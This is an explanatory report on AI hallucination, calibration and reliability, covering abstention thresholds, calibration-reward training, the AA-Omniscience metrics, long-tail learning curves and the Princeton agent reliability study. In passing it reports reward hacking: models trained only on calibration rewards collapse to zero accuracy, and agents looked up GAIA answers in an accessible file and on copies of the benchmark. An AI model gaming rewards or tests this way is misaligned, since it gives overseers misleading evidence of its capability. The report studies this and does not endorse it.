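A threshold of zero gives ordinary grading. India's JEE and NEET entrance exams have penalized wrong answers, as did earlier versions of the American SAT. Hallucination researchers have used such penalties too, but mostly without stating them in the prompt. Kalai and colleagues think that stating the threshold matters a lot. If the penalty is hidden, a developer has to guess how cautious to make the model, and no single model will do best under every penalty unless it is always right. If the prompt states the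 threshold, one model can do best under every penalty by answering when its chance of being right exceeds the threshold and saying "I don't know" otherwise.

They call this behavioural calibration. An auditor can test for it by asking the same questions at several thresholds and comparing the accuracy and error rates. The model never has to state a probability, which avoids odd replies such as a claim to be "1/365 certain" of somebody's birthday.

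The paper acknowledges that the thresholds are somewhat arbitrary. Ideally, the penalty would match the harm an error does, but that harm varies by user and question. The scheme also treats all errors as equally bad and ignores hedged answers.

### Objections to the argument

The causal claim is the weakest part of the argument, because Kalai and colleagues ran no training experiment. They show what a model that maximised its score would do, and that most scores reward guessing, but not how much of the guessing in a deployed assistant comes from this. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) similarly notes that the 2025 analysis names two contributors, the model's inability to retrieve a fact and its reward for not abstaining, but does not separate them empirically. To separate them, the 2026 paper compares questions about obscure but real items with questions that have no answer,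 because the model can retrieve about equally little in both cases but the honest reply is different.

Benchmark scores are probably one of several influences on how confidently models answer. Many developers also train assistants on people's ratings of their replies, and *I-CALM* (2026) cites evidence that this can amplify overconfident language. If raters prefer a confident reply to an admission of ignorance, new grading rules for benchmarks won't change that preference. But developers don't simply maximise accuracy. OpenAI released gpt-5-thinking-mini even though it got slightly fewer SimpleQA questions right than o4-mini.

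Another objection is that users may want guesses. Someone who asks for possible causes of a software bug can test each suggestion in a minute, so a wrong one wastes little time and a refusal is useless. A low threshold is correct for that person. A user or a company could set the stated threshold for each task, but somebody still has to choose the default.

The most important objection for reliability is that a model can be confident and wrong. If it is 95% sure of a false date, it will give that date at every threshold in the table. When Kalai and colleagues wrote, most models had calibration errors above 70% on Humanity's Last Exam, and none had reached 30% accuracy. With accuracy that low, calibration errors that large can only mean that the models' stated confidence was far too high.

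### How a model comes to decline or to answer

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced part of how a model declines to answer a question. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models at the time. They broke its internal activity down into features, which are patterns that tend to appear together with a recognisable concept, and traced which features strengthened or weakened others while the model worked on a question.

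In one experiment, a language model answered "basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declined to answer the same question about "Michael Batkin", a name it didn't know. The model declines by default because a group of "can't answer" features is active when a user asks the assistant a question. A familiar name activates other features, associated with known entities and known answers, which suppress the "can't answer" group, so the model answers. An unfamiliar name doesn't suppress the group, so the model says that it doesn't know.

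The researchers checked this by artificially activating the "known answer" features during the question about Batkin. The model then answered fairly consistently that he plays chess.

The same error can happen without interference. When the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. His name was probably familiar enough to suppress the model's default of admitting ignorance, even though the model couldn't recall any of his papers. It then produced the most plausible title it could.

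Familiarity with a name thus stands in for knowing the fact. This works well for Jordan, whom the model knows a lot about, and for Batkin, whom it knows nothing about, but badly for somebody whose name is common in the training text but whose birthday or list of papers is not. If this account is right, a model is probably more likely to confidently invent an answer when asked about an obscure detail of a famous person's life than when asked about a complete stranger.

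This evidence comes from one model that is now old, and the method satisfactorily explained the model's behavior on only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried. Current assistants may work differently. Still, the experiments show that a model can invent an answer even when it has a working mechanism for admitting ignorance.

### Training a model to state its confidence

If confidence is unreliable, one option is to reward a model for getting it right. Developers usually train reasoning models with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, the same rule as in most benchmarks. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, changed the rule. Their model writes an answer and then a confidence *q* between 0 and 1, and receives

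reward = *c* − (*q* − *c*)²

where *c* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is the Brier score, which comes from weather forecasting. A right answer given with 90% confidence earns 0.99. A wrong answer earns −0.81 with 90% confidence, but only −0.01 with 10%.

This reward doesn't encourage the model to give answers that are certain to be wrong and state a confidence of zero. Suppose an answer has a probability *p* of being right and the model states a confidence of *q*. The expected reward is then *p*² − (*q* − *p*)². For any given answer, this is highest when *q* equals *p*, so the model does best by reporting its true chance of being right. That leaves *p*², which grows with *p*, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

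Replacing the Brier score with log loss can make a deliberately wrong answer score higher than an honest attempt. Log loss is another standard measure of forecasts and also encourages honest confidence, but its penalty has no upper limit. With log loss, an answer with a 10% chance of being right and a stated confidence of 10% has an expected reward of about −0.23, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence gets 0.

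Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a test that requires combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the evidence it needed. To measure calibration error, they sorted answers into ten groups by stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy. A perfectly calibrated model has an error of 0.

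| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on six other tests | Calibration error on six other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Calibration reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The right-or-wrong reward raised accuracy on HotpotQA a lot, but the resulting model's stated confidence seems to have been close to 100% for every answer. The model was right 63% of the time, and its calibration error was 0.37, as expected if its stated confidence were always 100%. Its confidence was also no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. On the other tests, this training made calibration slightly worse than in the base model. The calibration reward nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA with almost no loss of accuracy, and roughly halved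 it on the other tests.

This comparison also comes closest here to testing the causal claim about grading. Both versions started from the same model and learned from the same questions, and the one trained with the right-or-wrong reward ended up far more overconfident. That supports the view that such rewards leave overconfidence in place, at least in one small model, but it doesn't show that leaderboards cause developers to use these rewards.

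Some of the improvement came from having the model reason about its uncertainty before stating a confidence, but the reward mattered much more. Merely prompting the ordinary version to reason this way reduced its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. A second model, trained separately to predict whether the first one was right, did nearly as well as the calibration reward, with errors of 0.07 on HotpotQA and 0.24 elsewhere, but this approach required training and running two large models.

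Damani and colleagues acknowledge that the results on unfamiliar tasks were still poor in absolute terms. Given one right and one wrong answer from these tasks, the model assigned higher confidence to the right one only about 68% of the time. It also sometimes expressed high confidence in several contradictory answers.

A model rewarded only for calibration can become well calibrated while getting every answer wrong. In one set of results in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026), the untrained model had 9.3% accuracy and a calibration error of 0.51. Training on log loss alone reduced the calibration error to 0.005, and training on the Brier score alone reduced it to about 0.05, but accuracy fell to zero in both cases. A model that is always wrong and always says so is very well calibrated, which is why Kalai and colleagues warn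 against using calibration error as a measure of hallucination.

### What AA-Omniscience measures

The most useful current figures on guessing come from AA-Omniscience, a benchmark run by the testing company Artificial Analysis. The original version, described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources and filtered out the easy and ambiguous ones. Each question has a short, exact answer. The model has no search tool, and its prompt states that admitting ignorance is better than answering wrongly.

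Another language model then grades each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The right answer is 24.8, so "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect.

Version 1.1, launched in October 2026, has 3,000 questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The company removed questions that had become too easy, so most models score lower than on the original version. The original questions are all in English, and many of their sources come from English-speaking countries. GPT-5 wrote them, which might also favour models from the same family, as Jackson and colleagues acknowledge.

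The benchmark's net score is

net score = 100 × (right − wrong) / all questions

The benchmark's score runs from −100 to 100. A wrong answer cancels out a right one, so answering raises a model's expected score only if the answer is more than 50% likely to be right, although the prompt doesn't state this threshold. A model that declined every question would score 0, which would have placed it fourth out of 36 models when the benchmark launched in November 2025.

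The benchmark also reports a hallucination rate:

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partially correct + not attempted)

This formula leaves out right answers, so the rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer on the questions it fails to get right. It is neither the share of all questions that the model gets wrong nor the share of the model's answers that are wrong.

On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page in early December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 (Max) led with 79% accuracy and a net score of 67. The difference implies that it got about 12% of all questions wrong. It failed to give a fully correct answer to 21%, so its hallucination rate was about 12/21, or 57%. At the other extreme, Artificial Analysis' *Gemma 4 26B A4B* page lists that small open model at 18.4% accuracy and a hallucination rate of 86.3%, so it got about 70% of all questions wrong.

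The table also includes two models from the original benchmark. They were tested on different questions, so their accuracy isn't directly comparable with that of the first two.

| Model | Version | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience | Wrong share of right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Max) | 1.1 | 79% | about 12% | about 57% | about 13% |
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | 1.1 | 18% | about 70% | 86% | about 79% |
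| GPT-5 (high) | original | 39% | about 49% | 81% | about 56% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | original | 16% | about 22% | 26% | about 58% |

Claude 4.5 Haiku's hallucination rate was less than half of Fable's, but most of the answers it gave were wrong. It kept its rate down by declining to answer very often.

People easily misread the hallucination rate. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, defines it as wrong answers divided by total answers, but reports a model with 54% accuracy and an 88% hallucination rate. Those shares add up to 142%, so the definition can't be right. Under the correct definition, the model got about 40% of all questions wrong.

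Under this formula, a model's hallucination rate can also rise when the model improves. Suppose a model answers 79 questions in 100 correctly and 12 wrongly, and abstains on the other 9. If it then learns the answer to one of the questions it abstained on, it still makes 12 errors, but its hallucination rate rises from 57% to 60% because those errors are now divided by the 20 questions it didn't answer correctly, instead of 21.

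The company's overall Intelligence Index, one of the two indices at the top of Google DeepMind's table, gives 10% of its weight to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% to a low hallucination rate, so an influential score now penalises guessing. For a model that already has 79% accuracy and a 57% hallucination rate, an extra guess will lower this part of the index even if it is right. The incentive to guess that Kalai and colleagues described has weakened at the top of this ranking, though it presumably persists on many other tests.

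Scores have risen quickly. At launch, the best net score was 4.8, for Claude 4.1 Opus, and the best accuracy was 39%. Artificial Analysis later listed Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at the top with a net score of 33 on the original questions. The December 2026 score of 67 came from the harder set. These figures are averages over fields that differ a good deal.

### When the more cautious model is better

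The model with the most right answers does not have the lowest hallucination rate. On Artificial Analysis' page, Gemini 4 Carbon (Medium) and Gemini 4 Argon (High) had the lowest rates, both at 4%, followed by LFM3-1.7B at 8%. Judging by its name, LFM3-1.7B is tiny, with about 1.7 billion weights.

A low hallucination rate is weak evidence of how much a model knows. Jackson and colleagues found that larger open models were more accurate but did not consistently have lower hallucination rates. A tiny model can get a low rate by declining to answer nearly every question. A model with an 8% rate still gives more wrong answers than right ones if its accuracy is below about 7%.

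Gemini 4 Carbon (Medium) was not among the top three models by net score, and the third-best score was 64. Given its 4% hallucination rate, Carbon's accuracy was therefore at most about 65%, at least 13 points or so below Fable's. But Carbon got no more than 4% of all questions wrong.

Which of two such models is better depends on how much harm an error does. Suppose one model gets 79 questions in 100 right and 12 wrong, like Fable, and another gets 50 right and 2 wrong, which is what a 4% hallucination rate means at 50% accuracy. If an error does *k* times as much harm as a right answer does good, and an abstention does neither, the models' values are 79 − 12*k* and 50 − 2*k*. These are equal when *k* is 2.9. The first model is better when *k* is 1, by 67 to 48, and the second is better when *k* is 5, by 40 to 19.

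The break-even point also depends on how much the cautious model knows:

| Accuracy of a model with a 4% hallucination rate | Wrong answers, as a share of all questions | Cost of an error above which it beats 79 right and 12 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 1.4% | 1.3 right answers |
| 50% | 2.0% | 2.9 right answers |
| 30% | 2.8% | 5.3 right answers |
| 10% | 3.6% | 8.2 right answers |

In a quiz, an error might cost no more than one right answer is worth. In a drug prescription, it could easily cost a hundred, and then even the 10% model would be the better of the two. (It would not be a good choice in absolute terms, since its value would be far below that of a model that always declined.)

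These penalties correspond to the confidence thresholds discussed earlier. If one error cancels out *k* right answers, a model should answer only when its confidence is above *k*/(*k* + 1). At the break-even penalty of 2.9, that threshold is about 74%. A bold model whose confidence was trustworthy could apply this threshold to its own answers, so users would not need to switch to a more cautious model.

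### What abstention can remove and what it costs

If Fable had correctly identified which of its answers were wrong, it could have withheld those 12 and kept all 79 right ones. Abstaining could remove every error of this kind, including invented birthdays, without the model learning any new facts.

Actual models have confidence levels that only imperfectly track whether their answers are right. Any threshold will therefore let through some wrong answers with high confidence, such as the one about Karpathy's paper, and block some right answers with low confidence. In the simulation by Yona and colleagues, the model had to withhold about half of its correct answers. Better discrimination between right and wrong answers would reduce this loss, so the 68% figure from the calibration training matters more than the low calibration error on HotpotQA.

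To avoid all errors, even an ideal program would have to leave some answerable questions unanswered. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) deals with pairs of sets that no program can fully tell apart. A standard example is the set of programs that stop and print 0 when run on their own code, and the set of those that stop and print 1. A system that always answered correctly for both sets would tell them apart, which is impossible. Any system must therefore make errors or abstain on some of these programs, even though each has a definite answer. Like the earlier results from computability theory, this gives no estimate of how often an ordinary user would run into the limit.

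An assistant that has to be highly reliable must decline many more questions. For a calibrated assistant to be right on 99.9% of the answers it gives, its average confidence in those answers has to be 99.9%. A confidence threshold of 99.9% corresponds to a penalty of 999 points per error. The assistant would have to decline most questions on which it was 99% sure, even though it would have answered 99 in 100 of them correctly. It would also need to distinguish a 99% chance from a 99.9% chance on subjects where it may have seen very few examples.

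## Rare cases and the cost of covering every subject

Requests have a long tail when a few kinds are common and very many are rare. Suppose 20,000 kinds each account for one request in 100,000. A developer could ignore any one of them, but together they make up a fifth of all requests.

A general chatbot probably faces a range like this, because it accepts whatever people type. Many users want an email corrected, but very few want to know what dose of an antibiotic suits a pet tortoise, or how a beekeeper should account for a second-hand van. Two requests are of the same kind, however they are worded, if learning to handle one enables the model to handle the other.

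Training and testing both reach the common kinds first. A model meets thousands of examples of a common kind before it meets one example of a rare kind. A tester who draws 1,000 requests at random has only about a 1% chance of drawing any particular one of the 20,000 rare kinds. Repairs also bring less and less benefit. Fixing a fault that affects one request in 100 removes 1,000 times as many errors as fixing a fault that affects one in 100,000, and the two repairs may take the same effort. A developer who starts with the most frequent failures will therefore pay more for each further cut in the error rate. (Models also fail now and then on common, easy questions, which rarity doesn't explain.)

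### How fast the unseen share shrinks

We can make the argument more precise by assuming that the frequency of each kind is proportional to its rank raised to the power −*s*, where the most common kind has rank 1. This is Zipf's law, named after the linguist George Zipf, who found that word frequencies roughly follow it with *s* close to 1. At *s* = 2, the tenth most common kind is a hundredth as frequent as the most common one. At *s* = 1.25, it is about an eighteenth as frequent, so the tail is heavier.

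Imagine a learner that masters a kind after a single example. After *N* examples, it has probably seen every kind with a frequency above about 1/*N*, which means those up to a rank of about *N*^(1/*s*). The kinds beyond any rank *R* have a total frequency proportional to *R*^(−(*s*−1)). Putting the two together, the unseen share (the missing mass discussed earlier) shrinks roughly as

*N*^(−(*s*−1)/*s*)

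Cutting the unseen share to a tenth therefore takes 10^(*s*/(*s*−1)) times as much data, or 100 times as much at *s* = 2 and 100,000 times at *s* = 1.25.

Marcus Hutter derived this curve in *Learning Curve Theory* (2021) and contrasted it with a finite list of cases, where the error falls exponentially. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) shows that for the simplest finite list, with *K* equally common kinds, the unseen share after *N* examples is *e*^(−*N*/*K*). The table compares a million equally common kinds with four endless lists that follow Zipf's law.

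| How common the kinds are | Unseen share after 1 million examples | Unseen share after 1 billion examples | Data needed for a tenfold cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million kinds, all equally common | 37% | effectively zero | 2.3 million more examples |
| *s* = 2 | 0.07% | 0.002% | 100 times as much |
| *s* = 1.5 | 0.9% | 0.09% | 1,000 times as much |
| *s* = 1.25 | 6.8% | 1.7% | 100,000 times as much |
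| *s* = 1.1 | 32% | 17% | 100 billion times as much |

At first, the unseen share is largest when all kinds are equally common, because no kind is common enough to learn quickly. But each further 2.3 million examples cuts that share to a tenth of its previous value, so it soon becomes negligible. With a long tail, each tenfold cut multiplies the total data needed. At *s* = 2, a developer who needed a million examples to reach some error rate needs 100 million for a tenth of that rate and 10 billion for a hundredth.

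A real model needs more than one example to master a request, but a related theory leads to a similar conclusion. In the "quantization model" of learning, a network learns separate skills, starting with those its training text requires most often. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* treats this as the same result, with skills in place of cases.

These results assume a value of *s* and don't estimate it for the requests that chatbots get. The difference between 100 and 100,000 is so large that the formula can't predict how much data the next improvement will need. It also assumes that new examples arrive in the same proportions as the old ones. Developers can get by with far less data if they pay specialists to write examples in neglected fields or give the model a search tool, but they have to know which fields are neglected.

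### Why narrow systems are easier to repair

A city's assistant for parking permits might need to handle only 200 kinds of question. If all are equally common, the chance that the next question is of a new kind after 2,000 questions is about 1 in 22,000. Staff can list all 200, write an approved answer to each and have the assistant pass any other question to a colleague. The real frequencies won't be equal, but a list of 200 is short enough for staff to fill the gaps without waiting for someone to ask.

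A system built for a narrow purpose can still be unreliable if it can give answers that nobody has approved. Rabanser and colleagues recount that a New York City government chatbot gave businesses illegal advice, and that Air Canada's chatbot told a customer he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip, which the airline's policy ruled out. A tribunal ordered the airline to pay damages.

Another advantage of approved answers is that correcting the one about refunds leaves the one about disabled bays unchanged. A language model uses the same weights for every subject, so training that corrects one kind of answer can alter others. In experiments by Damani and colleagues, training with a right-or-wrong reward made a small model much more accurate on one test. On six others, its accuracy did not fall, but its stated confidence became slightly less well calibrated.

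That experiment shows that side effects happen, but not that they are usually large. They matter more when there are many rare kinds of request, because a developer can retest the common kinds after each change but will probably miss a new error in a rare one.

### The march of nines

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's work on self-driving cars from 2017 to 2022, described improving reliability as a "march of nines" in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that "every single nine is the same amount of work." A demonstration that works 90% of the time has the first nine, but it still needs the second (99%), the third (99.9%) and later ones.

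Karpathy drew this rule from his experience with self-driving cars. A truck from Carnegie Mellon University drove itself on roads in 1986, and around 2014 a Waymo car took him on what he remembers as a perfect drive around Palo Alto. Yet in 2025 he still considered self-driving far from solved. He estimated that Tesla gained two or three nines in his five years there but said he didn't know the number, so the rule is an engineer's impression rather than a measurement.

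The assumption that each nine takes equal work is also more optimistic than the mathematics of the long tail. Under that assumption, going from 90% to 99.999% takes four times as much work as going from 90% to 99%. Under Zipf's law with *s* = 2, reaching 99.999% takes 100 million times as much data as reaching 90%. The formula gives equal work per nine for a finite list of equally common cases.

The two claims can both be true, because Karpathy was talking about work and the formula is about data. A company with 10,000 cars collects 100 times as much data per day as a company with 100 cars, without its engineers having to work 100 times as hard. Engineers can also search the recordings for rare events and train on those. But if their tools and fleet stopped improving, each nine would start to take more work than the last.

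Waymo's driverless taxis show how far such gradual improvement in reliability can go. Karpathy, who often rode in them, acknowledged in the interview that self-driving had begun to feel real. But he said Waymo still had few cars, they couldn't go to every part of a city, and remote staff were more involved than passengers might expect. He added that he didn't know the details of Waymo's system.

A company can limit a driving service to the streets its cars handle well, because it knows which road each car is on. A chatbot's developer would find it harder to exclude a rare kind of question, because the developer may not know that the model gets such questions wrong.

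Driving is also only one task. Karpathy noted that software engineering is broader than driving and that a coding mistake can do almost unlimited harm. But he agreed that companies can change and deploy software much faster than anything physical, so his timescale of decades may not apply to software.

### Whether models can generalise to rare requests

In the same interview, Patel raised the main objection to all this. He suggested that much of the work on self-driving went into basic perception and common sense, which language models now get from general training. A model with common sense can understand a person waving traffic down the road without having trained on that scene. Taking such a model into a new field might then be like taking a finished self-driving car to a new city, which is hard but doesn't take ten years.

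The objection is strong because most rare requests combine familiar parts. Perhaps nobody has ever asked for a limerick in Welsh about capital gains tax, but a model that has learned limericks, Welsh and tax can attempt one. With 100 forms of writing, 100 languages and 100 subjects, a model has only 300 parts to learn for a million combinations. On this view, better models should improve at common and rare requests together, and nobody needs to fix the rare ones one by one.

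Karpathy only partly disagreed. He accepted that language models generalise more than earlier systems, but thought they still had many gaps and did not generalise perfectly "out of the box".

Generalisation greatly reduces the number of things to learn, but some of those things may still be rare. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) analyses this case. Its artificial data come from reusable rules, somewhat as sentences come from a grammar, and the learner masters a rule once it has enough examples of it. If the mastered rules account for 99% of all rule uses and each item requires eight rules, the learner gets 0.99^8, or about 92%, of the items right. If the frequencies of the rules follow Zipf's law, the error shrinks in proportion to *N*^(−(*s*−1)/*s*), the same rate as before.

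So a learner that generalises can still have a long tail, but of rules. The derivation concerns classification, where the learner only assigns each item to a category, so it may not apply to writing text. It also does not apply to birthdays and other arbitrary facts, which have no parts to reuse.

Recent results give the objection some support. The best accuracy on AA-Omniscience, which largely tests rare cases, roughly doubled in about a year. The share of questions without a fully correct answer fell from 61% to 21%, which is fast progress but less than half a nine (one nine is a tenfold reduction). One more nine would take that share to about 2%.

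### The Princeton study

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University tested the claim that better models improve in every respect. They studied agents, which are language models that carry out a task in several steps with tools such as a web browser. The final version of their study covers 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. It divides reliability into four dimensions and measures them with twelve metrics.

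| Dimension | Metrics | What they measure |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome, mix of actions, order of actions, use of resources | Whether repeated runs of a task have the same result, by similar steps and at similar cost |
| Robustness | Faults, environment, prompt | How much accuracy remains when tools fail, data formats change or a user rewords the instructions |
| Predictability | Calibration, discrimination, Brier score | How well the agent's stated confidence matches and predicts its success |
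| Safety | Compliance, harm severity | How often the agent breaks rules, and how serious the breaches are |

The overall reliability score is the average of the first three dimensions, each scored from 0 to 1. The researchers report safety separately because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm the other 1% could still have a high average.

The team used two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that require browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, where the agent changes bookings and issues refunds. Earlier work had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so the team used the other 26.

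Each agent attempted each task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it. The team also had a language model reword every instruction in five ways, with typos and abbreviations like those real users type. In other runs, they made tools fail at random or changed the names and formats of the data. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was, from 0 to 100.

Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability rose only a little. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. The researchers suggest that consistent behaviour is easier with the fixed set of airline actions in τ-bench than in the open-ended web research GAIA requires.

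Calibration and safety improved noticeably, and most agents already handled tool failures and changed formats well. Reworded instructions still caused problems, especially on GAIA, where a slightly different reading can lead an agent to run a different search. Outcome consistency stayed fairly low, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers think that larger models vary more from one run to the next because they can solve a task in more ways.

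### What the updated results show

Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's online dashboard, explains several corrections to the first version. The original consistency formula mistakenly gave a score of zero to every task on which the five runs disagreed at all. The first section of this report uses the corrected formula. The team also found that agents could look up GAIA's answers in a file they could access and on websites that hosted copies of the benchmark, so it blocked access to both. The main finding stayed the same after these corrections.

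Reliability and accuracy are only loosely related in the dashboard's scores. Averaged over both benchmarks, the most reliable agent has a reliability score of 0.87 and an accuracy of 74.6%, while the most accurate agent has a reliability score of 0.85 and an accuracy of 80.0%. Two agents with accuracies of 27.6% and 46.7% both score 0.76 for reliability.

Princeton's *Provider* page for Google shows that Gemini 3.5 Flash, from May 2026, was far more accurate than Gemini 2.5 Flash, from April 2025. On GAIA it was also more consistent and less sensitive to rewording. Reworded instructions cut the older model's accuracy by 31% and the newer one's by 12%. But the newer model had worse discrimination, which is the chance that an agent gives higher confidence to a task it got right than to one it got wrong. A score of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss.

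| Model | Benchmark | Accuracy | Reliability | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | GAIA | 46.7% | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | GAIA | 79.2% | 0.84 | 0.57 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | τ-bench | 59.0% | 0.72 | 0.53 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | τ-bench | 80.8% | 0.86 | 0.52 |

This is a second measured case of a gain alongside a loss, in a much larger model than the one Damani and colleagues trained. It doesn't show that the gain caused the loss, because Google changed many things between the two models. The mix of tasks also changed. The newer model fails on fewer tasks, and the ones it still fails may be those where failure is hardest to notice.

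On τ-bench, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had 60.3% accuracy and a reliability of 0.81, according to Princeton's *GPT-5.2* page. Its successor, GPT-5.5, reached 79.5% and 0.89, according to Princeton's *Agent* page for that model. On GAIA, however, the researchers found GPT-5.5 no more reliable than its predecessor, with 62.8% accuracy and a reliability of 0.79.

How far reliability lags behind accuracy depends partly on how the study scores them. An agent that always fails is perfectly consistent, so a poor agent can still get a fairly high reliability score. According to Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku* page, that early-2024 model has 20.5% accuracy on τ-bench but a reliability of 0.70, which leaves little room to rise. The lag is modest if we compare how much of the gap to a perfect score is closed between the lowest-ranked and highest-ranked agents on the dashboard. Reliability goes from 0.69 to 0.87,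 closing 58% of its gap, while accuracy goes from 16.7% to 74.6%, closing 70%.

The overall score also makes reliability look better than it is because it uses the Brier score for predictability, and an agent that always reports 100% confidence gets a Brier score equal to its accuracy. On τ-bench, Gemini 2.5 Flash had 59.0% accuracy and a predictability score of 0.60, and Gemini 3.5 Flash had 80.8% and 0.82. That rise in predictability accounts for about half of the newer model's gain in reliability, and it is probably the gain in accuracy counted again.

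The results for single metrics are therefore more informative than the overall score. They support the view that better models improve in most respects, but not all. On GAIA, agents got better at estimating how often they succeed, but not at identifying which tasks they had failed.

The samples are so small that one task on τ-bench counts for almost four percentage points, and the team tested only one software setup per benchmark. The researchers called their findings tentative in *New Paper*, an AI as Normal Technology newsletter article about an earlier version of the study with 14 models. The newest models in the final version are from spring 2026, so the study doesn't cover later ones such as Claude Fable 5.2.

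### From agents to chatbots

Several of the twelve metrics are of little use for a chatbot that answers from memory, because it has no tools that can fail and it matters little whether it reaches the same correct answer by different steps. Outcome consistency, sensitivity to wording, calibration and discrimination still apply. The agents' consistency scores probably understate how consistent a chatbot is on short factual answers, because a small variation early in a long task can change every later step.

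The weakness in discrimination seems more likely to carry over, since it concerns how well a model can evaluate its own work. DeepLearning.AI's news item *GPT-5.5 Outperforms, Hallucinates* describes a similar pattern outside the Princeton tests. GPT-5.5 topped leaderboards for coding, visual puzzles and overall intelligence, but it had difficulty distinguishing questions it could answer correctly from those it couldn't.

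Both benchmarks use a fixed set of tasks that does not sample the rare requests a chatbot gets from the public, so neither directly measures how well models handle them. The tests with reworded instructions come closest, because they present familiar tasks in wording the agent may never have seen. Gemini 3.5 Flash lost about an eighth of its accuracy on GAIA when only the wording changed, so even one of the newer models did not generalise fully across different wordings of the same request.

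## Occasional failures on easy questions

Models sometimes get easy, common questions wrong, even when the wording hasn't changed. The long tail can't explain these errors, because the training text contains plenty of similar questions.

A random failure is an error that appears on some attempts at a question but not others. A systematic failure recurs on nearly every attempt at a particular kind of input. Two models could both be 98% accurate on the same 1,000 questions but fail in these different ways. One might have a 2% chance of error on every attempt at every question, while the other always gets the same 20 questions wrong and the remaining 980 right. A test that asks each question once would give them about the same score, so we have to repeat the questions to tell them apart.

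### Telling random failures from systematic ones

Pass@k is the share of questions that a model gets right on at least one of *k* attempts, and pass^k is the share that it gets right on all *k*. If a model answers a question correctly with probability *p* and its attempts are independent, it gets that question right at least once with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k* and every time with probability *p*^*k*. Averaging these probabilities over all the questions gives the expected pass@k and pass^k. Majority voting, in which the system answers a question several times and returns the most common answer, also distinguishes between the models.

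The third model in the table is also 98% accurate, but it fails half the time on 4% of the questions and never on the rest. The row for voting assumes the worst case, in which all wrong answers to a question are the same.

| Measure | 2% chance of error on every question | Always wrong on the same 2% of questions | Wrong half the time on 4% of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 98% | 98% | 98% |
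| pass@4 | 99.99998% | 98% | 99.75% |
| pass^4 | 92.2% | 98% | 96.3% |
| pass^16 | 72.4% | 98% | 96.0% |
| Majority of five attempts | 99.992% | 98% | 98% |

When all failures are systematic, repeating a question doesn't change the result. When they are random, pass@k rises towards 100% and pass^k falls towards zero, so the gap between them widens with every extra attempt. Voting, a remedy discussed in a later section, removes nearly all random failures, but it only moves the result towards the model's most common answer. If a model gets a question wrong on 60% of attempts and always gives the same wrong answer, a majority vote over five attempts will be wrong 68% of the time.

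Random failures are easier to notice, because a user who asks twice will usually get two different answers. A systematic failure gives the same wrong answer each time, which looks like confirmation. Once found, though, a systematic failure is easier to manage, as the first section explained.

### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of easy questions that Google DeepMind released on 24 November 2026. The test combines repetition with small changes to the question, and has 544 prompts in 136 families of four. One prompt shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many mugs at the front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

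The researchers began with widely shared social media posts that showed new models making elementary mistakes. They expanded these into a pilot set of 500 prompts and sorted the skills involved into 23 narrow abilities, such as counting objects, following formatting instructions and simple arithmetic. They then wrote new "seed" questions, each of which had to meet three requirements:

- It tests only one of the abilities.
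- At least one of five existing models gets it wrong at least once in four attempts. The five were OpenAI's GPT-5.5, two Claude models (Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7) and two versions of Gemini 3.1 (Pro and Flash-Lite).
- Reviewers agree that it is simple to explain, that people can solve it without special knowledge, and that a leading model's failure on it would look absurd.

This produced 321 seeds. The finished exam covers 20 of the abilities. Each family consists of a seed and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). The models had no system prompt and could not search the web or run code.

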